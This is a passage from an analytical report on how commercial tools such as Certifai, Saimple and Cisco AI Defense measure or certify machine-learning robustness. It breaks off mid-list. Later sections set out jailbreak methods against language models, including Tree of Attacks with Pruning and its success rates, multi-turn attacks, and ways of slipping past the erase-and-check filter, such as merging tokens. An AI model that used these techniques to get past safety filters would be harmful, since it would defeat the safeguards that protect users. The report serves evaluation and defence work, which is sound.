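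The same failure can happen by accident. A sigmoid unit's output levels off at both ends, where its slope can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed. Goodfellow's argument is theoretical and includes no experiments.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes inputs. These designers can apply the rounding step as usual but ignore it when computing gradients, because the rounded input is almost equal to the original. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, came from research on attacks.

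The test of the correction used a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet photographs. One version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the photographs as JPEG files. Both steps mask gradients. With the correction, the average CLEVER scores for these versions were 19% to 28% lower than for the network without either step.

This answers the staircase example well if the user knows about the staircase. It does not prevent silent failures, because the user can correct for gradient masking only after recognising its cause. Goodfellow's more general objection, that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound, also stands.

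Certifai doesn't compute gradients, so a flat slope cannot distort its score in this way. It can test a staircase model like any other, without a correction like CLEVER's, which an auditor with only black-box access could not apply. But without gradients, its search may still miss close counterfactuals, particularly when a model has many inputs.

### The record of attack-based evaluation

Robustness estimates based on attacks have often fallen once someone tried a stronger attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

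Croce and Hein responded to such failures in 2020 with AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient-based attacks and one that only queries the model. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

The pattern has continued with language models. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences against malicious prompts and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

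A ranking could survive weak attacks if they overestimated every model's distance equally, but the data of Weng and colleagues include a counterexample. They also ran an attack called I-FGSM, which repeats the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues in small steps. Both attacks succeeded on every image, with these average ℓ2 distances to the second most likely class:

| Network | I-FGSM | CW attack | Ratio |
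|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.073 | 0.287 | 7.2 |
| MobileNet | 1.771 | 0.190 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.682 | 0.212 | 7.9 |

The comparison is unfair to I-FGSM, which limits the largest single change rather than the ℓ2 distance. But it shows how a ranking can go wrong, because the ratio is higher for MobileNet than for ResNet-50 by enough to reverse their order.

When researchers suspect gradient masking, they usually design an attack for the particular network, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* describes as often difficult and time-consuming. Certifai runs the same kind of search on every model, which makes the scores easy to produce. But if the search works poorly on a model's decision boundary, the model will look more robust than it is.

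### Other searches that found closer counterfactuals

The developers of the research method later published evidence that its search gets worse as the number of features grows. *FASTER-CE* (Sharma, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a new method that compresses the data into fewer dimensions before searching. The older method did well on census data (14 features) and German credit data (20 features). On Lending Club loans, with 55 features, its counterfactuals were on average 1.88 away from the original inputs, compared with 1.29 for the new method's best setting.

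The older search therefore overestimated the average minimum distortion in that test by at least 46%, because 1.29 is also only an upper bound. Sharma and colleagues explain that a genetic algorithm scales poorly with the number of features when the number of generations is limited. A model with more features could therefore get a higher CERScore just because it is harder to search.

The commercial product's robustness score appears to have no published independent test. The only outside comparisons found for this report used rebuilt versions of the research method. Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021) wrote their own version for *GeCo* because the original was not publicly available, and *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) did the same.

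GeCo is also a genetic search, but it starts from the original input and first changes one field or group of related fields, then more if necessary. Schleich and colleagues compared it with a rebuilt version of Certifai's search on decision trees for credit card and census data. GeCo's counterfactuals were closer to the original input on average, and the rebuilt version took 5.6 times as long. On the credit card data, GeCo changed an average of 1.27 features and the rebuilt version changed 3.15.

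These results may be worse than the original's. Schleich and colleagues found no clear description of how Certifai creates its first set of points, so they started from existing records that had the desired prediction and met their constraints. This produced no counterfactual for 2.1% of the census cases. They note that the final result depends heavily on the starting points. That is a problem for a robustness score, because two implementations of the same published method could give the same model different scores.

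### A test against exact distances

Schleich and colleagues tested GeCo on artificial classifiers for which the closest counterfactual is known in advance. Each classifier had up to 12 conditions, each a threshold on a single feature, and approved a case only if it met all of them. On 100 credit card cases that failed every condition, GeCo's distances were always close to the optimum. Nobody appears to have tried this check with Certifai.

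A test of the robustness score could apply the same idea to real models. Decision trees are the easiest, because each leaf, or end point, covers a fixed range of values in every field. For every leaf with a different class from the input's, a tester adds up how far the input lies outside the leaf's range in each field. The smallest total is the minimum distortion.

Suppose a tree approves an applicant in two cases, with income and debt measured in units of their MAD:

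- Income is at least 3.2.
- Income is at least 3.0 but below 3.2, and debt is below 2.0.

An applicant with an income of 2.5 and a debt of 2.4 is 0.7 away from the first leaf and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 away from the second, so the minimum distortion is 0.7. If Certifai reports 0.84 for this applicant, it overestimates the distance by 20%.

If a neural network is small enough for a complete verifier to settle every check, the verifier can find the minimum distortion to any chosen precision by bisection. Even if each check took 116 seconds, the limit in the aircraft benchmark of the 2026 verification competition, ten checks on each of 100 inputs would take under 33 hours.

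The whole test could then run as follows:

1. Train about 30 models on the same data, including trees and networks of different sizes, with different random seeds and amounts of smoothing.
2. Choose 100 inputs that nobody used for training. Use the same distance formula, field ranges and categories for Certifai and for the exact calculation.
3. Divide each distance from Certifai by the exact minimum distortion. A ratio below 1 would mean that the two calculations differ in their settings or that one contains an error.
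4. Rank the models by their Certifai score and by their average minimum distortion, and compare the two rankings.
5. Repeat the search with new random seeds, then repeat the whole test on data with 5, 20 and 50 features.

With thirty models, the rankings are very unlikely to match by chance, since even ten models can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Certifai's secret scaling function would not prevent the comparison, because a function that always rises with the average distance leaves the ranking unchanged. The test should also compare the score with the shortest exact distances for each model, since a model with a high average can still have a few fragile inputs.

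If the ratio were about 1.2 for every model, the distances would be too long, but the score would still rank the models correctly. If it were 1.1 for trees and 1.6 for neural networks, a network could score higher than a tree whose minimum distortion was up to 45% larger than the network's. A buyer could then use the score only to compare models of the same kind, and only if the ratios within that kind were similar.

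## The AI Trust Index and what buyers were told

Certifai averages the robustness score with three other scores to produce the AI Trust Index (ATX). CognitiveScale advertised this index from the day it launched Certifai, and some of its claims went well beyond what its technical documentation supports.

### A weighted average of four scores

CognitiveScale's *AI Trust Index* defines the ATX as a weighted average of the scores for robustness, fairness, explainability and one performance measure, such as accuracy. The four weights are equal by default. Users can change them, or set one to zero if they consider that factor irrelevant to their use case.

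Suppose a loan model scores 20 for robustness, 90 for fairness, 90 for explainability and 95 for accuracy. The index then depends on how much weight the user gives to robustness:

| Weight of robustness (the others stay at 1) | Calculation | ATX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20 + 275) / 4 | 73.75 |
| 0.58 | (11.6 + 275) / 3.58 | 80 |
| 0 | 275 / 3 | 91.7 |

The model is the same in all three rows. A buyer who sees only the index can't tell whether a score of 91.7 comes from a robust model or from a decision to leave robustness out. The buyer needs the weights and the four separate scores, and the company should set the weights before it runs the scan.

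With equal weights, a point of robustness also counts as much as a point of accuracy, although accuracy is the percentage of correct answers and the robustness score is a distance put through a secret scaling function. In the two-moons tutorial, the network that CognitiveScale would choose has a robustness score of 21.09, so its index would be only 80.3 even if every other score were perfect.

The index also depends on which performance measure the user chooses. Suppose 5% of borrowers default, and the loan model flags 40% of them along with a few borrowers who would have repaid. Its accuracy can still be 95%, because most borrowers repay. Its recall, the share of defaulters it flags, is 40%, so replacing accuracy with recall lowers the index from 73.75 to 60.

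### The fairness score

CognitiveScale's *Fairness* describes five ways to compare groups such as men and women. One of them, burden, uses the search for counterfactuals. If the model refuses an applicant, their score is the distance to the closest approved version of them that the search finds. Applicants whom the model approves score zero. A group's burden is the average score of all its members.

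Certifai then compares the burdens with a Gini index, a measure of inequality, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is 100 if all groups have the same burden and 0 if one group bears all of it. For two groups with burdens a and b, a formula that fits this description is

fairness = 100 · (1 − |a − b| / (a + b))

CognitiveScale does not state this formula, but the formula roughly reproduces a published example. For burdens of about 0.175 and 0.05, it gives a score of 44, while CognitiveScale reports 41.8.

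Here is a case with two groups of 100 applicants each:

| | Refused | Average distance of those refused | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Group B | 20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

The fairness score is 80, and group B appears disadvantaged, even though the model refuses twice as many applicants from group A. Demographic parity, another of the five measures, compares only approval rates. Its score is similar, at 75, but by this measure group A is disadvantaged. The two measures assess different things, so a user needs to see the group figures as well as the score. In 2019, Sharma and colleagues left a comparison of their fairness measure with earlier ones to future work.

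Certifai's version of demographic parity can also give high scores to very unequal models. It divides the gap between the groups by the largest approval or refusal rate. If a model approves 5% of men and no women, the gap is 0.05 and the largest rate is the 100% refusal rate for women, so the score is 95.

When a user checks several features, such as gender and age, the overall fairness score is the lowest of the individual scores. Adding a feature can therefore lower the overall score but never raise it. A user can also check a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, a lender can supply applicants' gender just for the scan.

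The scores can be quite uncertain. In the two-moons tutorial, CognitiveScale assigned the data points to two groups in three different ways and scored the same network each time:

| How the groups relate to the true classes | Fairness score | Lower and upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 7.2 | 2.4–14.0 |
| Partly related | 41.8 | 27.0–56.1 |
| Unrelated | 93.0 | 80.4–99.4 |

The scores rise as the groups become less closely related to the classes, as they should. But the second row spans 29 points, enough to move an equally weighted index by about seven points.

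### Explainability and the effect of a weak search

The explainability score measures how many fields a counterfactual changes. According to CognitiveScale's *Explainability and Explanations*, a counterfactual that changes one field scores 100, and the score falls as more fields change. The model's score is the average over the tested inputs.

A high score means that short explanations exist, but the model may still not behave sensibly. For example, a one-point drop in glucose changed the prediction for a diabetes patient. CognitiveScale itself called this questionable, yet it would score 100 because it involves a single field.

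If the user measures fairness by burden, three of the four parts of the index depend on the search for counterfactuals. With any of the other fairness measures, only robustness and explainability do. A search that misses the closest counterfactuals affects each part differently:

- **Robustness** goes up, because the reported distances are too long.
- **Explainability** often goes down, because a poor search may change fields that it could have left alone, as the rebuilt version of Certifai's search did in the credit card test of Schleich and colleagues.
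- **Fairness** stays the same if the distances are too long by the same factor in every group. Otherwise it can move either way.

In the example with two groups, suppose all distances are 50% too long. The burdens become 0.30 and 0.45, and the score remains 80. If only group A's distances are too long, both burdens are 0.30 and the score rises to a perfect 100.

Errors in the robustness and explainability scores can partly cancel out in the index, so a plausible ATX is no evidence that the search worked well. Certifai's preference for changing few fields can also raise both scores at once. If one counterfactual changes three fields and lies 1.0 away, and another changes one field and lies 1.3 away, choosing the second gives higher scores for both robustness and explainability, even though the first is closer.

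### The launch claims

CognitiveScale announced Certifai on 16 September 2019. CognitiveScale (2019) called the AI Trust Index the first "FICO-like composite risk score" for black-box models and listed five dimensions: fairness, explainability, robustness, data rights and compliance. The company credited the index to AI Global, a non-profit, working with CognitiveScale, academics and industry groups.

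A FICO score is a credit score that American lenders use to judge borrowers. The comparison suggests that the ATX is a standard measure, but a company can choose the weights in its own ATX, which borrowers can't do with their credit scores. Lenders can also check credit scores against repayment records to see how often people with a given score default. CognitiveScale appears to have published nothing similar about how often models with a given ATX fail.

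The index's list of dimensions kept changing. In November 2019, CognitiveScale (2019) repeated the FICO comparison but counted six dimensions. *Certify Trustworthiness of Your AI Applications With Cortex Certifai*, an Info-Tech Research Group analyst note from the launch period, lists the six as fairness, robustness, explainability, accuracy, compliance and auditability. It presents the score as a way to compare a model with others in the industry and decide whether the model is ready to go live. The index had its four documented parts when Henderson and colleagues described the toolkit in 2020, and a press release by CognitiveScale (2021) lists the same four.

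None of the four parts measures data rights or compliance. A lender's model would get the same ATX whether or not the lender had the right to use the records it was trained on. CognitiveScale sold a compliance tool, but describes it as a questionnaire in the Enterprise edition, separate from the scan. CognitiveScale still claims in its documentation of the index that the ATX captures risks from non-compliance and data privacy problems.

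The claims about the search were also too strong. In AIwire's *Attacking the AI Trust Gap*, Manoj Saxena, CognitiveScale's executive chairman, said that running altered data through a model hundreds of thousands or even millions of times starts to show "exactly where the boundary conditions are". He said a scan takes six to eight hours, or as much as tens of hours, depending on the hardware. But a search of any length finds only individual points on the far side of the boundary.

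Red Hat Marketplace's *Cortex Certifai*, a sales listing for version 1.3, makes the boldest claim. It says the product "will ensure your AI systems are" robust "and cannot be fooled", as well as fair and explainable. A scan can't ensure any of this, because it measures a model without changing it. A developer can use the results to build a better model, but scanning that model would still not prove that nobody can fool it. Even a valid mathematical certificate covers only a stated set of input changes. Anyone who advertises such a guarantee also has to consider the rules on misleading claims.

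The same listing is labeled "Certified enterprise ready". This presumably refers to Red Hat's checks on the software, so the label does not certify any model that a customer scans.

### Thresholds for approval

CognitiveScale gave different readers different advice about what to do with a score. In its guide for data scientists, the company declines to recommend "hard thresholds for robustness or fairness" and tells users to set limits that suit their use case. It compares this with accuracy, where 80% may be good enough for one purpose and unacceptable for another.

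CognitiveScale's description of the robustness score suggests that compliance officers might approve models that meet a certain threshold, and that business managers might choose the model with the highest score for production. The data scientists' guide, however, recommends choosing by measures that use true labels. The fairness documentation also suggests that compliance officers might reject models below a threshold.

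The advice on thresholds is not strictly contradictory, since a company could set its own limit, but an officer has little basis for choosing one. The scaling function is secret, so a robustness score of 80 has no plain meaning like that of 80% accuracy, where one answer in five is wrong. An officer who required a score of at least 80 would reject the network that CognitiveScale prefers in its own tutorial.

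A threshold for the whole index is even less useful. If the minimum is 70, the loan model at the start of this section passes with an ATX of 73.75, despite its robustness score of 20. If the minimum is 80, the model fails at equal weights but passes if someone reduces the weight of robustness to 0.58.

A threshold based on distances would be easier to interpret. A lender could save the counterfactuals and require that no more than 5% of tested applicants have one within a distance of 0.1. If the search finds one that close for 8% of applicants, the model has failed, because each counterfactual is a real change of prediction. If it finds one for only 3%, the model may still exceed the limit, because the search may have missed others.

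### Watching for drift

CognitiveScale advises data scientists to record the robustness score of the chosen model and make sure it doesn't move too far in either direction once the model is in use. If the model and scan settings stay the same, a lasting change in the score mainly reflects a change in the data. A falling score suggests that more applicants lie close to the boundary between approval and refusal. A rising score can also be a warning, because the new applicants may be unlike those in the training data.

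Small changes in the score may be noise. Two default scans, each accurate to within 10%, can differ by about 14% from sampling alone, and the random search adds further variation. Before setting an alarm, a lender could repeat the scan several times on the same month's data to see how much the score varies.

CognitiveScale also recommends the ATX for following a model over time, but an equally weighted index stays the same if robustness falls by 20 points and fairness rises by 20. The performance part of this month's index also has to come from older loans, because nobody knows yet which new borrowers will repay. The lender learns more by tracking the four scores separately.

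### From CognitiveScale to Tecnotree

CognitiveScale spent over two years developing Certifai before launching it, first with the Canadian government and later with banks, insurers and healthcare companies. It initially offered the product by invitation only. The insurer Jackson National was an early customer, and Saxena told AIwire that one of the world's five largest banks was also adopting the tool.

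On 10 December 2022, Tecnotree, which sells billing and customer management software to telephone companies, acquired CognitiveScale's intellectual property, including the Certifai, Cortex and Truststar platforms and 108 granted patents. Tecnotree (2022) reported that it paid 600,000 dollars in cash and assumed 5.4 million dollars of debt, and called the deal a "limited-asset purchase". In its announcement of the sale, CognitiveScale discussed the future of Cortex but did not mention Certifai.

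Tecnotree's *Thought Leadership* (2024) still promotes the tool, under the name "Sensa Certifai", and still refers to AI Global and the Trust Index. It also claims that Tecnotree's products comply with the EU AI Act, but that does not make a customer's model compliant.

Certifai still appears on Tecnotree's website in 2026. On a page about a Gartner report from August 2025, Tecnotree describes it as a governance platform that "ensures compliance, transparency, and fairness across AI systems". The description mentions explainability, bias detection and continuous monitoring, but not robustness or the ATX.

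Tecnotree's newest work on AI governance is MODaaS, a system that chooses an AI model for each task, controls costs and keeps records for audits. Tecnotree and the software company Databricks demonstrated it in June 2026. TM Forum's *Helping telcos scale AI safely without slowing innovation* describes the system but does not mention Certifai.

Tecnotree appears not to have published a technical explanation of how the current version of Certifai calculates its scores. The detailed public documentation dates from when CognitiveScale owned the product, so a buyer in 2026 would have to ask Tecnotree whether Certifai still calculates a robustness score and an ATX, and whether it still uses the old formulas.

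## What other commercial assurance products measure

Few commercial products prove robustness instead of estimating it by search. Numalis in France and Safe Intelligence in Britain sell tools that can prove a lower bound on the minimum distortion. LatticeFlow AI and Cisco, which bought the start-up Robust Intelligence in 2024, sell tests and attacks that produce estimates. Nearly all products for language models are also tests.

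### Saimple

Numalis began in 2015 with software to improve the accuracy of calculations in aircraft code, according to its *Ensuring technology serves society's best interests*. The software used abstract interpretation, a technique the company later applied to neural networks. Numalis offers the resulting product, Saimple, as a cloud service or for installation on a customer's own machines (*Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation*).

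Saimple is a bounding method, like interval bound propagation, but it replaces simple intervals with shapes that Numalis developed and doesn't publish. According to Numalis's sales slides, the user supplies a model, an input and a type of noise with a stated intensity. If every output that the noise could produce lies within one class, Saimple returns "guaranteed", which is a certificate for that noise. Otherwise it returns "not guaranteed", which may only mean that the bounds were too loose.

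The most detailed public account of Saimple in use is *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Numalis wrote the report with Airbus Protect and the French testing laboratory LNE, so it isn't an independent test.

The largest image model in the report is a version of YOLOv5 with over 21 million parameters, which draws boxes around damage in photographs of aircraft. The researchers let every pixel value in a patch around each box change by about one step in either direction. Even a patch of 50 × 50 pixels with a single value per pixel then has 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. Saimple proved that all 105 boxes in 48 photographs would stay the same. The detector had classified only 61 of these boxes correctly, so 44 of the proofs were for wrong answers. Each check took about 30 minutes, and for larger changes Saimple's approximation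 was too loose to give a meaningful result.

Saimple also returns the range of each output. In slides from the same project, EASA (2024) lists one box whose objectness, the score for whether the box contains anything, lies between 0.4477 and 0.4616. If the detector shows every box that scores above 0.40, this one is certain to remain. With a threshold of 0.45, the box might disappear because part of its range is below the threshold.

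The proofs apply to a modified network. The original used an activation function called SiLU, which takes a lot of computation to bound, so the researchers replaced it with LeakyReLU and retrained the network. On a small test set, average precision, a measure of detection quality, rose from 52% to 80% for one class of damage and fell from 67% to 15% for another. The researchers used the original network for their stress tests with blur and changes in brightness, so those results and the proofs describe different networks.

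Saimple has also analysed other kinds of model. For a speech recogniser, the researchers added noise to a recording and increased its intensity from 0.00001 to 0.008. The words "thank you" were still certain to appear in the transcript when they ran out of computing power, so the result is only a lower bound on the noise the model can tolerate. In a classifier of heart rhythms, more than two thirds of the inputs in one class failed the check at the higher of two noise levels. EASA calls these inputs unstable, but a failed proof doesn't show that they are. The failures did help identify several mislabelled recordings.

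The choice of perturbation set can matter more than the choice of tool. In another experiment, the researchers used ERAN, an academic verifier, on a small network that recognises craters for a spacecraft landing. ERAN certified 1,212 of 1,312 images when every pixel could change by one step, but only 157 when every pixel could change by two. In their slides, the researchers ask whether this is a "limitation of the formal approach or true vulnerability", and leave a comparison with attacks to future work. They then allowed changes only along a thin line, where radiation might leave a streak on the camera image. ERAN certified half of the images even when the pixels on that line could take any value from black to white.

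Buyers can't easily compare Saimple with other verifiers, because it appears never to have taken part in the public verification competition. PyRAT, which also uses abstract interpretation, came second in the 2024 competition, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024).

### Safe Intelligence

Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, founded Safe Intelligence in 2021. The company raised £4.15 million in 2025. In *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, Silverman gives the example of an aircraft autopilot. The platform checks a landing under the full range of lighting that a sunset could produce, whereas an ordinary test checks it under one particular sunset. According to Silicon Canals, the company also offers "robustification", which retrains a model to remove the weaknesses found.

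The platform verifies neural networks and decision trees on images and tabular data. Lenders often use many trees at once and add up their scores, which creates a difficulty similar to the one that shared inputs cause in a neural network. Suppose a model approves a loan if the scores of two trees add up to more than zero:

- Tree 1 gives +2 if income is at least 3.0, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +2 if income is below 3.5, and −1 otherwise.

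Suppose an applicant reports an income of 3.2, which may be wrong by up to 0.4. In that range, one tree gives −1 only for incomes below 3.0, and the other only for incomes of at least 3.5. Adding the two worst cases gives −2, so the proof fails, even though no single income can produce both scores. A verifier that discards impossible combinations finds the true minimum of +1 and can certify the approval.

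Safe Intelligence appears to have published no case study that gives both the size of a customer's model and its certified radius. Its research does include large networks. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) present H²V, a method for validating robustness to geometric changes to an image. They tested it on ImageNet with networks as large as ResNet152 and on vision transformers. The largest model size the company has reported is 300 million parameters, according to AI Engineer, a conference site.

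H²V can handle such networks because it searches over the few numbers that describe the geometric change rather than every pixel. It runs a single curve through the whole space of these numbers, which reduces the problem to a one-dimensional search. The search relies on a limit to how fast the margin can change along the curve.

An example with rotation alone shows how the proof works. Suppose the margin is 0.5 for the original photograph and 0.4 after a rotation of 10 degrees, and that it can change by at most 0.1 per degree. The lowest value it could reach in between is

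(0.5 + 0.4)/2 − 0.1 · 10/2 = −0.05

This does not show whether the class changes. If the margin at 5 degrees is 0.45, the same formula gives a margin of at least 0.225 for the first half of the range and at least 0.175 for the second. Both are positive, so the class stays the same for every angle from 0 to 10 degrees.

The weak point is the limit of 0.1 per degree, which H²V estimates from the points it has tested, much as CLEVER estimates the steepest slope. If the margin can change by 0.3 per degree, it could fall below zero between 5 and 10 degrees, and the conclusion would be unjustified. Zhang and colleagues state conditions under which the method is provably sound. They also tested it outside those conditions on a large set of benchmarks and found no incorrect results. A buyer should ask whether the conditions hold for their model, because otherwise the result is an estimate.

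### LatticeFlow AI and Cisco

LatticeFlow AI is a Swiss company co-founded by Martin Vechev, one of the researchers behind ERAN and *CTBench*. Although Vechev has worked on verification, the company's main product is a governance platform built on tests. Pulse 2.0's *LatticeFlow AI Acquires AI Sonar To Add On-Prem Discovery* reports that LatticeFlow has bought a tool for finding AI systems that employees use without their employer's knowledge.

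The company's method for language models, COMPL-AI, is public. The company developed it with ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, and Guldimann and colleagues described it in 2024. COMPL-AI translates the EU AI Act into technical requirements and assigns benchmarks to them. A user connects a language model, and the software runs the benchmarks and produces scores between 0 and 1.

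Some robustness benchmarks check whether a model still answers correctly after harmless changes such as typing errors. Others use contrast sets, which contain texts that a person has edited just enough to change the correct answer, for example by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. Unlike a robustness certificate, a contrast set tests whether the answer changes when it should, so a model that gives every input the same answer fails. Both kinds produce estimates, since they cover only the edits in the test set.

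Robust Intelligence started with automated stress tests for conventional machine-learning models and later moved to language models. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy the company, and built the technology into AI Defense, a security product it introduced in January 2025. AI Defense runs automated attacks on a customer's model and can filter the model's inputs and outputs once it is in use.

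One of the attack methods is public. Mehrotra and colleagues, including researchers at Robust Intelligence, introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. An attacking language model writes several versions of a request that the target should refuse.
2. A second model discards versions that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. The target answers the rest, and the second model rates how fully each answer complies.
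4. The versions with the highest ratings go into the next round.

Like Certifai's genetic search, this method needs only query access and keeps the most successful candidates. It obtained forbidden answers from leading models of the time for more than 80% of the requests tested.

Such a test produces an attack success rate. In January 2025, Cisco's researchers tried 50 harmful requests from a public collection on several models. All 50 attacks succeeded against DeepSeek R1, and 13 succeeded against OpenAI's o1-preview. Each success is a real failure of the model, but the 37 failed attacks on o1-preview do not establish that it would resist other attacks.

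Later work at Cisco shows how much the success rate depends on the attack. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. These attacks succeeded in 26% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. That was two to ten times the rate for single messages, so a report based only on single messages would have made the models look much safer.

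### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) as open-source software in 2018 and gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in 2020. It is a library for programmers, not a finished assessment, and different functions produce different kinds of evidence:

- Attacks such as DeepFool and the AutoAttack set return altered inputs, and hence upper bounds on the minimum distortion.
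- An implementation of CLEVER returns an estimate of a lower bound.
- Randomized smoothing returns a certified radius with a stated probability of error.
- A verifier for tree models returns a proven lower bound in ℓ∞.

A buyer can use ART to check a commercial score. One of its attacks, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's predicted class, so it works wherever Certifai does. It starts from any input with a different class, moves towards the original input by bisection until it reaches the class boundary, and then tests random points nearby to find which way the boundary slopes. It uses the slope to step closer to the original, then repeats the process.

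If Certifai reports a counterfactual at a distance of 0.84 and HopSkipJump finds one at 0.70, measured with Certifai's own formula, then Certifai's search missed a closer input. If HopSkipJump finds nothing closer, a closer input may still exist. For a tree model whose structure is available, ART's verifier can add a lower bound.

### Why language models mostly get test results

Certificates for images rely on a norm, because a small change in pixel values leaves the content of a picture intact. Text has no equivalent, since replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse the meaning, while a paraphrase may change every word and preserve it. EASA says most verifiers can't easily process language models because nobody has properly defined local robustness for them.

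The number of possible changes is also enormous. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who adds 20 tokens to a prompt can choose among about 10⁹⁴ combinations. The output is free text, so it doesn't fall into a fixed pair of classes with a margin between them. Another model or a person has to judge whether an answer is acceptable.

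Willmott, chief executive of the vendor Safe Intelligence, describes the same obstacles in *Spec27*. He writes that methods developed for vision and tabular data don't carry over well to language models, partly because testers often have no access to the underlying model. His company therefore introduced a separate testing product, also called Spec27, in 2026.

A Spec27 user writes down how an AI application should behave and what it should withstand. The software then generates test cases and alters them with a choice of adversarial methods, using a similarity measure to keep their meaning close to the original. Willmott (2026), in *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet*, argues that such a specification stays useful when a company switches to another model. The test results don't carry over, so the company has to run the tests again.

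### Erase-and-check

Researchers can prove more about a filter, a separate classifier that labels each prompt as harmful or safe before the language model sees it. The best-known method is erase-and-check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues' *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It protects against attackers who add up to d tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter.

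In the simplest case, the attacker can add tokens only at the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on, up to its last d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds k tokens to the end, where k is at most d. Whichever tokens the attacker chose, erase-and-check recovers P when it deletes the last k, and the filter labels it harmful. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, and it doesn't fall as d grows. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 added tokens, the method was guaranteed to detect more than 90% of the harmful test prompts and still accepted more than 90% of the safe ones.

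The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If they can form one block anywhere in the prompt, the method has to try deleting every possible block. If they can be scattered, it has to try every combination of positions. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including the added ones, it needs this many runs of the filter:

| Added tokens, at most | At the end | One block anywhere | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
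| 1 | 2 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 3 | 200 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 4 | 298 | 166,751 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,811 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

If each run takes a tenth of a second, checking 20 tokens at the end takes about two seconds, checking a block of up to 20 takes three minutes, and checking three scattered tokens takes more than four and a half hours. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these give no guarantee.

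More checks also mean more false alarms, because one harmful label is enough to reject a safe prompt. If the filter wrongly rejected 1% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts and 1,811 checks would reject practically all of them. The real increase is smaller because the shortened prompts are similar, but the proof does not bound the increase.

The guarantee covers only added tokens, so it excludes paraphrases, translations and some additions that merge with the original text. Suppose the filter detects "how to pick a lock" and the attacker adds "smith". If "locksmith" is a single token, deleting it also removes "lock", so the filter never checks the original request.

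### Newer guarantees for language models

A few methods make guarantees about the language model's answers. SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the attack works. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this is rarely true in practice and allows a small probability that the attack survives the changes. That probability still has to be estimated from known attacks, and a new attack may survive more often.

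*Shh, Don't Say That!* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which limits how likely a model is to give a particular off-topic answer, whatever the prompt. It uses a second, smaller language model, called the guide, which is trained only on texts about the permitted subject and is never given the user's prompt.

Write L(y | x) for the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) for the probability that the guide assigns to y. The system draws an answer of N tokens from the main model and releases it only if

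L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where k is a setting that the operator chooses. If the system makes up to T attempts, the probability that it releases y is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so an attacker can't raise it. For example, let an off-topic answer have 10 tokens and a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the guide. With k = 3 and one attempt, the chance of that answer is at most 2⁻⁷⁰, or less than one in 10²¹.

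This bound applies to one specific answer, and there are so many possible off-topic answers that their combined probability may still be substantial. The method also blocks useful answers to which the guide assigns low probability, and it doesn't check whether an answer on the permitted subject is true. None of the commercial products described here appears to offer such a certificate.

### Comparing the products

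| Product | What goes in | What comes out | Bound or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saimple | Model, inputs, type and size of noise | "Guaranteed" or "not guaranteed" for each input | Proven lower bound if "guaranteed" |
| Safe Intelligence's platform | Neural network or decision trees, inputs, range of changes | Verification results and weak points | Lower bound from sound verification; with H²V, only under stated conditions |
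| LatticeFlow AI's COMPL-AI | Access to a language model | Benchmark scores from 0 to 1 | Estimate |
| Cisco AI Defense | Access to a model or application | Successful attacks and their share | Estimate |
| Spec27 | Written specification, access to an application | Results of generated tests | Estimate |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Model, with its weights or structure for some functions | Altered inputs, CLEVER scores, certified radii | Depends on the function |
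| Certifai | Tabular data, query access to a model | Score from 0 to 100 | Estimate based on upper bounds |

Five questions help a buyer interpret a result from any of these products. The proofs for the aircraft damage detector show what specific answers look like:

1. **Which norm, or which other set of changes?** The proofs cover the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞), but only within a patch around each box.
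2. **Which radius, and in what units?** The radius is about one step in pixel value. By contrast, a sample screen in Numalis' slides shows only "Delta max: 0.00225". If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is little more than half a step in an 8-bit image.
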